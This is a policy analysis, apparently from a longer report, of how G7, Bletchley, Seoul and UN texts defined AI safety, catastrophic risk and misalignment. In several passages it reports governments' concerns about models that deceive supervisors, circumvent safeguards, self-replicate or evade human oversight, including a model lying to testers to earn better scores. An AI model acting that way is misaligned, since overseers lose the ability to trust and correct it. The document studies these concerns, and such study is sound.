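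The G7 resolved a similar ambiguity in another passage of the code. The American companies had agreed to share information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", without specifying who might make the attempts. The G7 version specified attempts "by AI actors", a term its ministers used for developers, deployers and users. The G7 therefore thought of circumventing safeguards as something people do in October 2023, but by May 2024 ministers in Seoul were describing it as something a model might do.

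The code states a scale only for the chain reaction, which could affect "up to an entire city", a whole community or a whole "domain activity", a phrase it does not explain. Harm on that scale is catastrophic but falls well short of extinction. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* still called the code a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does. A reader who already held that view could find support in the lines on weapons and self-replication, but the governments did not state it.

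### What the governments endorsed at Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, after the heads of three leading AI companies had discussed existential risk with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Hawks in Sunak's party objected to inviting China, but according to Ritchie and colleagues, his team thought that an agreement without China would mean far less. China sent a delegation and endorsed the summit's declaration on the first day, as did the United States, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and others. New Zealand added its name a year later.

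*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the familiar aim that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The governments note that AI is already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health care and the courts, and that it poses "significant risks" there too. They call it critically important to address human rights, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy, among other matters. Safety is one concern among many in this list, as it was for the OECD in 2019.

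The fourth paragraph shifts to "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. Its few sentences contain nearly everything new in the declaration.

The governments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today's" could mean November 2023, in which case the category keeps growing and includes a great many ordinary models by 2026. It could also mean the date of reading, in which case the category contains only the leading few models, and a model that could help someone make a virus drops out once better ones arrive, though it is as dangerous as before. The American companies had avoided this problem in July by covering only models stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others they named. The Bletchley definition also extends to some "narrow AI" that could cause harm. A program that only designs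 proteins might qualify, although it is hard to see how it would match a chatbot's capabilities.

The text then lists two routes to harm: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misalignment entered the summit texts through the second.

The phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is vague in several places. "Issues of control" could mean a model that occasionally ignores an instruction or one that nobody can switch off. "Relating to" could mean that misalignment causes the trouble with control or merely accompanies it. The governments also do not specify whose intent they mean. A model that does exactly what a terrorist asks is aligned with one human's intent, so they presumably meant the developer's, or perhaps society's, but developers and societies want different things. Still, the phrase describes a danger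 that the OECD's 2019 definition of AI had hardly allowed for.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This wording treats catastrophe as the extreme case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Most importantly, it covers unintentional as well as deliberate harm, so China, the United States and 26 other countries accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe that no one intended. The G7 had not included this in its code of conduct two days earlier, which names weapons as the only mass-casualty danger outright.

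The countries did not specify who would suffer the harm. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that they had agreed on a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", but the reporter added those two words.

Readers disagree about what "safety" meant at Bletchley. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, quote the frontier paragraph and take the word to refer to the risks of the most advanced systems. John Tasioulas, as mentioned earlier, thought it had come to cover almost every value there is. The declaration gives some support to both readings. Its agenda for further work is only about frontier risk, which favors Araujo and colleagues, but its opening paragraphs favor Tasioulas.

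### What Bletchley left out

The declaration does not mention extinction or any other existential harm. It also lacks the phrase "loss of control", which the British government had used in its own discussion paper a week earlier. The governments express special concern about biotechnology but do not mention biological or any other weapons, even though all seven G7 members were present and had just published a code that names four kinds.

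The declaration sets no threshold of capability or risk at which anyone has to act. It says companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The governments promise to identify and understand risks and to act "as appropriate". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded by calling for binding requirements on the companies that develop powerful AI.

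People at the summit did discuss stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several suggestions:

- Governments should in time turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law or regulation.
- Governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, so that it has to pass through "gates" before release.
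- Officials could test models early in training, and not only when the developer has finished.
- Governments could set limits on how often a machine may "fail or surprise".
- AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch".

The last of these is close to what Japan's experts had recommended in 2017, though they had not insisted that it be infallible.

The summary also lists loss of control among the harms that participants found "particularly pressing". But the summary is the host's own account, which no other government endorsed. Its differences from the declaration do not prove that anyone refused these ideas, because the governments agreed the declaration on the first day and some of the discussion took place on the second. The participants agreed to return to the more ambitious proposals at the next summits.

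The same document also records that many participants wanted governments to deal with false information, crime, bias and inequality as urgently as with frontier risks. Others pointed out that developing countries will feel the effects of AI but may lack the technology to build it.

On the second day a smaller group met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, together with the main Western AI companies. They agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release, which was probably the summit's most practical result. China had endorsed the description of the danger but was not part of this plan.

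### Seoul's two texts

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. This time leaders and ministers adopted separate texts on successive days, and the two differ so much that quoting only one misrepresents what the Seoul summit agreed.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
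| Who endorsed it | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Strongest word for the danger | "Catastrophic" | None | "Severe" |
| Wording on control | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | None | Models that "evade human oversight"; "misalignment" |
| Place of safety | Main subject | One of three goals | One of three goals, with the most paragraphs |

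The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), came from the same ten countries and the EU that had made the testing plan at Bletchley. They describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". In the one sentence on frontier AI, they recognize its developers' "particular responsibility" and "note" some promises by companies. The rest is about compatible rules, democratic values, diversity and sustainable development. They address catastrophic harm only indirectly, by referring to Bletchley and the G7's code.

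The leaders still supported safety by welcoming cooperation among the new AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and by attaching an annex on safety research. But that annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), calls safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This treats safety as a means to innovation, much as the G7's innovation ministers had in Montreal in 2018.

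The companies made firmer promises than the governments did. Sixteen firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI, agreed to explain how they assess risks and which risks they consider "intolerable", Channels TV reported. They also promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks within tolerable limits. Each firm would set its own limits, so a reckless company could comply by setting loose ones.

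The next day, ministers went into far more detail, describing two kinds of severe risk in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

One risk the ministers named is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. They evidently chose the word "meaningfully" to exclude minor help, such as a chatbot repeating a textbook. They left out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the G7's code includes. They also left out states that might use AI to improve their own arsenals, which was perhaps the only way to get 27 governments to agree.

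The ministers in Seoul also warned that a model could "evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. Governments had already raised manipulation and deception at Bletchley, but there they were worried about AI that can "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", such as a faked video of a politician. In Seoul the concern was that a model might deceive the people who are supposed to supervise it.

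In the same passage, the ministers refer to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. The word "propensity" takes them further than any earlier declaration. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. If two models can both lie to their testers, but one never does and the other lies whenever lying earns a better score, only the second is misaligned. Testers can measure a capability by asking the model to perform a task as well as it can, but to measure a propensity they have to observe what it does without being asked.

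The ministers then acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models that can act with a high degree of independence. "Misalignment" shortens the Bletchley phrase about human intent to a single technical term. As a safeguard, the ministers suggest "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", but they have just described models that evade oversight, and they do not explain how the overseers would notice the evasion.

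The ministers in Seoul also planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this in its headline as 27 nations and the EU setting "red lines". The ministers did not specify what would happen to a model that crossed a threshold, whereas the companies had agreed not to deploy such a model.

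The ministers never used the word "catastrophic", and wrote "severe" instead. They were much more precise than the Bletchley Declaration about how control might fail, but vaguer about how bad the result would be. "Severe" may have suited the work on thresholds better because it is easier to place on a scale, but it is also a milder word that a government can apply to a large data breach.

### Why China's name is missing

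China endorsed neither Seoul text. Ritchie and colleagues note that it refrained from signing the leaders' declaration but did not rule out taking part in future. They do not explain why it refrained.

Disagreement about the risks is an unlikely explanation. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. It quotes 2024 requirements from China's main cybersecurity standards committee that companies be cautious about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". These capabilities are close to the list the ministers adopted in Seoul. However, a standards committee does not make foreign policy, and Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks. Their collection therefore shows that the subject was not taboo, but not how common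 such views are in Beijing.

The political wording may better explain why China did not endorse the leaders' text. The leaders wanted to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is not in the Bletchley Declaration. But the ministers left that phrase out of their statement, and China did not endorse that either.

The choice of forum may have mattered more. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. The Seoul texts instead gave a large role to a network of safety institutes, to which China did not belong. China was also not the only country to drop out. Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not among the countries in the ministerial statement, which Mexico and New Zealand joined.

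### More detail, less prominence

At a summit in spring 2024, governments gave their most technical description of misalignment up to that point and also widened the agenda beyond safety. These two changes had different causes.

The detail in the Seoul ministers' statement probably came from specialists. Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up the following February. Araujo and colleagues describe these three as technical bodies with no regulatory powers whose central activity is evaluating advanced models. Evaluators need something more specific than "issues of control" to test, such as whether a model lies to its supervisor or can install a copy of itself on another computer. The ministers use the terms of this work when they write about capabilities, propensities, safeguards and thresholds. They also had a new source, the interim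 version of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and they "note" its publication. The statement does not identify its drafters, so the role of the institutes is an inference from its language.

Safety lost prominence because both the hosts and the participants had other priorities. China Daily (2024) reported that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted his country to pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity "harmoniously". Many participants at Bletchley had already asked for more attention to development and current harms, and the three-part theme partly met that request. France, the next host, had made innovation a high priority and would rename the event the AI Action Summit. Araujo and colleagues observe that people involved in AI policy in India accepted that safety was relevant but were thinking mainly about health, education and agriculture.

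Covering more than one theme may have made the technical language easier to accept. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the ministers' paragraph on AI systems evading oversight, in a statement that also promised them help with training, research and access to the benefits of AI. It is impossible to tell from the text whether any of them saw this as an exchange.

Safety remained prominent despite the demotion. Six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs under the ministers' three themes are about safety, and The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) still placed it "front and centre" of the agenda. Because safety had acquired its own institutes, research network and expert report, leaders had less need to explain it themselves, but they could also stop mentioning the dangers without appearing to change their minds.

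### The Apulia communiqué

The AI section of the G7 leaders' communiqué from Apulia, Italy, in June 2024 does not mention catastrophic harm, misalignment or systems that escape human control. The leaders had recent agreed language on severe risks to draw on, because all seven countries and the EU had endorsed both Seoul texts a few weeks earlier. In the communiqué, they promise to "build on the outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit", but they do not repeat that language.

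Their main AI project was an action plan on the use of AI at work, covering productivity, job quality, workers' rights and retraining. They welcomed Italy's decision to set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the UN's development agency. They wanted small firms to adopt AI and competition authorities to monitor the industry. They recognized the need for a framework for military AI and insisted that AI must not interfere with judges' decisions. In the passage on biotechnology, a field that had especially worried the governments at Bletchley, they supported "responsible innovation", including where biotechnology converges with AI.

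The leaders still address safety by pledging to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", a stock phrase by then, and promising closer coordination among the members' AI institutes. In the opening paragraphs on AI, they specify only risks to human rights and the risk that countries will adopt incompatible rules.

This omission is weaker evidence than a deletion from a short text on AI would be. The communiqué also covered Ukraine, Gaza, migration and many other subjects, and leaders can keep such a document short by referring to other texts instead of repeating them. The G7 leaders referred to their own code of conduct, for which they planned a reporting framework and a "brand" to identify participating organizations. The list of nuclear weapons and self-copying models was therefore still part of G7 policy, but readers of the communiqué had to look it up in the code.

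## Who put these concerns on the agenda, and what did they give up?

In 2023 a fairly small group persuaded governments to write about catastrophic harm and misalignment. It included AI scientists, campaigners, the heads of three AI companies and a few British officials. Its most important member was the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. To bring other governments along, the British kept the Bletchley text general, accepted a broad meaning of "safety" and asked for no legal commitments. Whether this had any lasting effect depends on how new standards spread between governments.

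### How a norm spreads

The best-known theory comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors of a certain kind, such as the standard that armies should treat medics as neutral. Norms start with norm entrepreneurs, people who work to make others accept them. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the Red Cross. Entrepreneurs need a frame (language that makes people see an issue in a new way) and a platform (an organization to push it from).

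If a norm's advocates persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this rarely happens before a third of all states have accepted it. It also requires the support of some "critical states", without which the norm would fail in its purpose. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years to win over the first twenty countries, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalization, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted.

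Finnemore and Sikkink were not writing about AI or about the wording of declarations, but their stages translate fairly easily:

| Stage | What happens | What it would look like in declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments | New wording appears in open letters, a host's own papers and one or two hedged declarations |
| Tipping point | About a third of states accept the norm, including critical ones | Some 65 governments endorse the wording, with the United States and China among them |
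| Cascade | Other governments follow | The wording turns up in forums whose hosts never campaigned for it, and governments that omit it explain why |
| Internalization | People stop arguing about it | Negotiators copy the wording without discussion, or no longer bother to mention it |

The last row is hard to interpret, because a declaration may leave out a subject that everybody accepts or one that nobody cares about. One way to tell which is whether governments that depart from the norm feel they have to justify themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials, who kept explaining why they needed land mines in Korea, which they would not have had to do without a norm against land mines.

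The theory is also about conduct, while "AI could cause a catastrophe" is only a belief. The norm campaigners wanted in 2023 was roughly that responsible governments should treat this risk as part of their job, and responsible companies should let outsiders check their models for it.

### From two letters to a summit

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, new regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. The signatories included Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, and Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, according to Ritchie and colleagues. But in a white paper the same month, British ministers called it premature to regulate the large models behind ChatGPT. They soon announced a £100 million taskforce, meant partly to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in the technology.

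On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the second letter, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The framing was effective because it put an unfamiliar danger next to two that governments already spend money on, and because the signatories asked for no specific action. The pause never came, but within six months 28 countries had endorsed a milder version of the second letter's idea.

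Six days before that letter appeared, the three company heads met Sunak in Downing Street. Accounts differ on who proposed a summit. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a Politico article, report that the visitors argued that Britain could lead one. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting recall that Sunak surprised his guests by raising the risks, asked why they had signed the extinction statement, and invited them to a summit his government was already planning. The statement had not yet been published, so the company heads may have already signed it, or the two people may have merged separate conversations. The joint statement issued that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions "existential threats" and calls Britain well placed to lead international discussion, but does not mention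 a summit.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London, though on AI ethics, so the companies did not invent the idea. But the company heads discussed international cooperation with the prime minister before his June announcement of the summit, an opportunity few other people had.

Several of the entrepreneurs then took government roles. In June Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth, a signatory of the March letter, in charge. Hogarth recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped design the taskforce, became Sunak's representative for the summit. According to TIME, he was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms.

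Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, answered MPs' questions a week after the summit. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records their answers and is the fullest first-hand account of their thinking. Clifford based his case for urgency on the growing spending on new models and their unpredictability, not on superintelligence. He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies would spend ten to a hundred times as much on the models due in 2024, and that even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

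Clifford used "safety" to mean both who gets access to dangerous capabilities and how far a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user". He named the user's intent, whereas the Bletchley text had not specified whose intent mattered.

### What the organizers conceded

China was easier to bring in than the British had expected. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford describes the talks in Beijing as "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave his team a presentation on models that copy themselves and on weapons of mass destruction, the same risks that Western campaigners talked about.

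The British gave up detail in the declaration, which Clifford told MPs they had to keep "relatively high-level". He expected limited agreement globally and more among Western countries and their allies, so the organizers divided the second day. Ministers from all the countries discussed the science, while Sunak's smaller group discussed testing. Quartz reported that China missed the second day, but Clifford said its minister attended the wider session.

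Clifford believes China accepted even a thin text because it felt behind in AI that autumn, and he doubts it would have done so six months later. China's absence from the Seoul texts fits this explanation, but the wording of those texts suggests China may have had other reasons.

The United States wanted a different concession. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. A White House background note lists "Defining AI Safety" as one of the speech's goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris argued that safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Her examples included a pensioner who loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly jailed after biased facial recognition. She asked whether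 these harms were not "existential" for the people concerned.

This stretches the word a long way, since losing a health plan is terrible but does not end humanity. The two large-scale threats she mentioned, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, both involve people misusing AI, and she did not bring up systems that escape control. Only a week earlier, Sunak had warned that humanity could, in an extreme and unlikely case, "lose control of AI completely", as ITPro Today reported.

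The opening paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration refer to bias, privacy and human rights, which covers much of what Harris asked for. She can't be given sole credit, because many other participants wanted the same thing and Clifford would not discuss the negotiations. He did say that three big questions remained open: how broad "safety" should be, whether developers should publish their most powerful models, and what would happen to countries that cannot build any. National pride also played a part. Sunak had just promised the world's first AI safety institute when Harris announced an American one, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the United States as unwilling to cede much leadership to its ally.

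The British accepted the broad definition more readily in words than in practice. Clifford agreed with the committee's chair, Greg Clark, that unacceptable bias is a safety risk. Mian then contrasted "the safety side", where the government was investing heavily, with "non-safety issues" in how people use AI, which he would leave to existing regulators. When Clark asked whether bias in software that screens tenants was a safety matter, Mian replied that safety includes present issues too. Both officials were probably sincere. They used "safety" broadly in diplomacy and more narrowly when deciding what the new institute should do first.

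Binding duties are a different case, because the British government did not want them either. Sunak had said in June that he hoped to make Britain the home of "global AI safety regulation", but by late October his answer was "not to rush to regulate". Clifford described the declaration to MPs as "not a treaty" and acknowledged that companies could walk away from the testing agreement the next day. Harris called voluntary commitments only a first step and wanted legislation. The campaigners who had asked in March for regulators, certification and liability were the ones who gave something up.

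The concession that mattered most later may have been control over the agenda of future summits, though hardly anyone noticed it. Britain secured two more summits, in South Korea and France, which kept the subject on the calendar. When an MP asked whether they would be about safety, Clifford replied that both hosts had accepted them on that basis, but that "it will be for the hosts". Because the summits had no charter, Britain could not stop the next host from using them for something else.

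### A report to argue from

The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley as the "State of the Science" report. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that its model was the IPCC, the UN body that summarizes climate research for governments, though he was careful about the comparison. He thought countries could not make progress together until they were closer to a consensus on the science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was making a similar comparison at the time. Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year* that he wanted governments to treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

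Under the plan, each of the 28 countries would nominate an expert, preferably an academic and not someone with large commercial interests. Bengio would chair, and a small British secretariat would do the clerical work. The experts would not do new research or make recommendations. They had six months, because the organizers wanted the report ready for the next summit and thought that UN bodies would take too long.

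A shared scientific report was potentially useful to negotiators. If one delegate wanted to mention loss of control and another called it science fiction, the first could cite a report whose advisory panel included an expert from the other's country, instead of having to argue about computer science. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, concludes that the organizers designed the process to build political as well as scientific consensus.

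The first full edition of Bengio's report came out in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts. They sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and "systemic" risks such as job losses and environmental damage. They settled the dispute over how broad "safety" should be by including all of these. This made the report easier to accept but less useful for holding anyone to a particular concern, since a government that cares only about jobs can cite it just as well as one that fears extinction. The report also differs from the IPCC's in an important way, because governments never approved its summary line by line. That process makes it hard for governments to disown IPCC reports later.

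### Did the companies write the agenda?

Critics suspected from the start that the AI companies had steered the summit. The Downing Street meeting and what followed it lend this some support. According to TIME, British officials at first asked the companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. When the companies refused, the officials dropped the request, admitted privately that it had been a mistake, and decided it was better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonize them. They did get the companies to promise not to log the government's tests.

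Ritchie and colleagues note that opponents of special rules for frontier AI also feared that such rules would concentrate power. A company that already has a leading model might benefit if governments decided that such models were too dangerous for newcomers to build or give away.

Mian replied that the government had set up its institute so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The organizers also invited Mistral, a French company that publishes its models, because they wanted the case for doing so to be heard. And several of the people who had raised the concerns, including Bengio and Russell, were academics.

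The critics have a stronger case about the remedies than about the dangers. Scientists with no product to sell had described the same dangers, so the companies did not need to introduce the idea. But governments settled for voluntary testing on terms the companies could accept, and the British record shows the government giving way when companies objected.

### Were present harms crowded out?

A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, reported that critics objected to the event's narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge complained that the policies people care about were not on the agenda.

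Mian thought reporters had "massively oversold" the split between present and future risks. He said the civil society groups that attended did not all belong to one camp. One session opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when there were clues that the user was working class.

The criticism is weak as a complaint about the text, because the Bletchley Declaration covers present harms at some length, but it is harder to dismiss as a complaint about money and attention. Britain had promised £100 million over two financial years for the taskforce and its successor. Meanwhile, Clark pointed out that public bodies had published only six records in more than a year under a voluntary scheme for disclosing the algorithms they use. Ministers might well have neglected that scheme without a summit, so this does not prove that one concern displaced the other, but it does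 show that endorsing a broad list of risks did not commit the host to working on all of them.

### Is a tested model a safe one?

A more fundamental objection came from safety engineering. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe (2025) argues that experts and governments have confused safety with the reliability of models. Dobbe follows Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings.

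A facial recognition program can be very accurate and still be dangerous, because a government can use it to persecute a minority more reliably. A weather model can often give wrong forecasts without endangering an aircraft, because pilots have live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. We would therefore learn little about whether anyone is safe by testing the program alone. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can specify in advance all the settings in which people will use it. He also objects to calling the resulting harm "unintended" when the developer could have foreseen it.

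There are good answers to part of this criticism. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recognizes the need for system safety approaches. Testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon is different from measuring reliability, since a model that helped more reliably would be more dangerous. It is also worth knowing whether a model tends to deceive its supervisors before anyone decides where to use it.

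But Dobbe is right about how governments came to favor testing. Mian told MPs that the use of AI across the economy was a long and complicated subject, whereas frontier safety had a "simpler" answer: the state pays experts to test models before release. That is an argument from convenience. The British institute had tested 16 models by January 2025. Testing makes people safer only if someone acts on the results, and TIME observed that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether the companies had acted on them.

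### Was there a tipping point?

*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) called Bletchley a major diplomatic breakthrough, and getting the United States and China to endorse the same warning was one. But it was not a tipping point, because too few countries endorsed the warning. The 28 that did were about a seventh of the UN's membership. Even counting every EU member, the total is 49, well short of a third.

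The number of countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration does not prove there was a tipping point, because Britain chose the guests and nobody else could join on the day. Later events are better evidence. After a tipping point, governments should have joined faster and with less persuasion. Instead, 27 countries endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, one fewer than at Bletchley, and China was not among them. The G7 leaders then left the subject out of their June 2024 communiqué, and there is no sign that anyone expected them to explain why.

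An international campaign can succeed without a critical state, as the campaign against land mines did without the United States. But a ban on land mines still protects people in the countries that observe it, whereas a catastrophe caused by a Chinese or American model would also reach countries that had endorsed a declaration.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest why this norm might have had trouble. They say clear norms tend to do better than vague ones, and neither Bletchley nor Seoul defined a violation. They also cite earlier work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who found that campaigns spread well across countries when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and when the chain from cause to harm is short. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a virus fits that description fairly well, but a misaligned model that escapes its makers' control does not, because the listener has to accept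 several unfamiliar steps before anyone gets hurt. This may be why Harris spoke about the first danger and not the second.

The theory is of limited use here because it cannot predict when a norm will tip, as the original paper acknowledges, and because eighteen months is very short compared with the eighty years that women's suffrage took.

The safety institutes spread more successfully than the wording. By Rachovitsa's count, other countries set up seven within about two years of Britain's. The institutes gave people who worry about dangerous models permanent government jobs, and Finnemore and Sikkink think professionals often carry norms into government because their training teaches them what to value. The British institute was still operating in 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, the institute was the only body outside the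 United States that got access to assess the model's safety. CEPA also says governments are pursuing so many separate AI safety efforts that the result is "a cacophony".

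## What does safety mean in UN and G20 texts?

While the G7 and the AI summits wrote about dangerous models, the UN General Assembly and the G20 mostly used "safe" to describe AI that respects human rights and helps countries develop. They also treated unequal access to AI as one of the dangers of AI. None of the Assembly's main resolutions on civilian AI mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control, although the scientific panel that the Assembly created wrote about both in 2026.

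### The American resolution of March 2024

The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024, less than five months after Bletchley. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the text, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats "safe, secure and trustworthy" as one phrase and defines it by nine qualities: human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, "sustainable development oriented" and responsible. It does not define "safe" separately. A safety engineer would recognize "reliable" and perhaps "explainable" as safety qualities, but under this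 definition a medical program that made no errors could still fail for not being inclusive if it worked only in English.

The preamble lists harms that badly or maliciously designed AI could cause. Such AI could hold back the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets for poverty, health, schooling and other issues), widen the digital divide, reinforce inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine public information and violate privacy. The list ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", but the governments don't explain what kinds of accidents or threats they mean.

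The resolution attributes all these harms to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI, which covers both careless developers and criminals. A misaligned model might count as improperly designed, but the wording doesn't convey that a developer could follow good practice and still produce one. The resolution also doesn't grade harms by severity. Its passage on human oversight is about reviewing automated decisions and giving redress to people harmed by them, such as someone refused a pension by a computer, and has little to do with shutting a system down.

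The governments first resolve to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides". They then promise to promote safe AI, and immediately add that the standard for it must "promote, not hinder" equitable access. This order suggests they are partly worried that safety rules might keep AI from the countries that need it, whereas the worry at Bletchley was that powerful AI might arrive without enough safety.

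The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used stronger language when presenting the draft. She told the Assembly that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", as SC Media reported, but her example was deepfakes that damage political debate. Kamala Harris had used "existential" in a similarly broad sense in London the previous November.

### Three more texts

China sponsored the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. It is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, as China had co-sponsored the American text. The resolution also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which suits China because its companies cannot freely buy American chips.

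The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a much longer declaration. In it, governments committed to a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, and they set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

| Text | Who led the talks | Harms | Military AI | Unequal access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Setbacks to development, discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious actors | Outside its scope | A risk in the preamble and the subject of the first commitment |
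| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Chiefly the gap in capacity between countries | Outside its scope | The subject of the whole text |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Mostly harms to rights, development and public information | Covered separately in the Pact for the Future | The first of its five objectives |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | None as such; it sets topics for discussion | Outside its scope | One of the purposes of the Dialogue |

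The Compact comes closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley. Its signatories recognize that emerging technologies bring new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and they see a need "to ensure human oversight of technology". The unknown risks could include losing control of AI, but the wording is broad enough to cover almost any other risk.

That same month, the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report used blunter wording than the governments did, stating that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". The governments took up the experts' ideas for new institutions but did not include that statement in their text.

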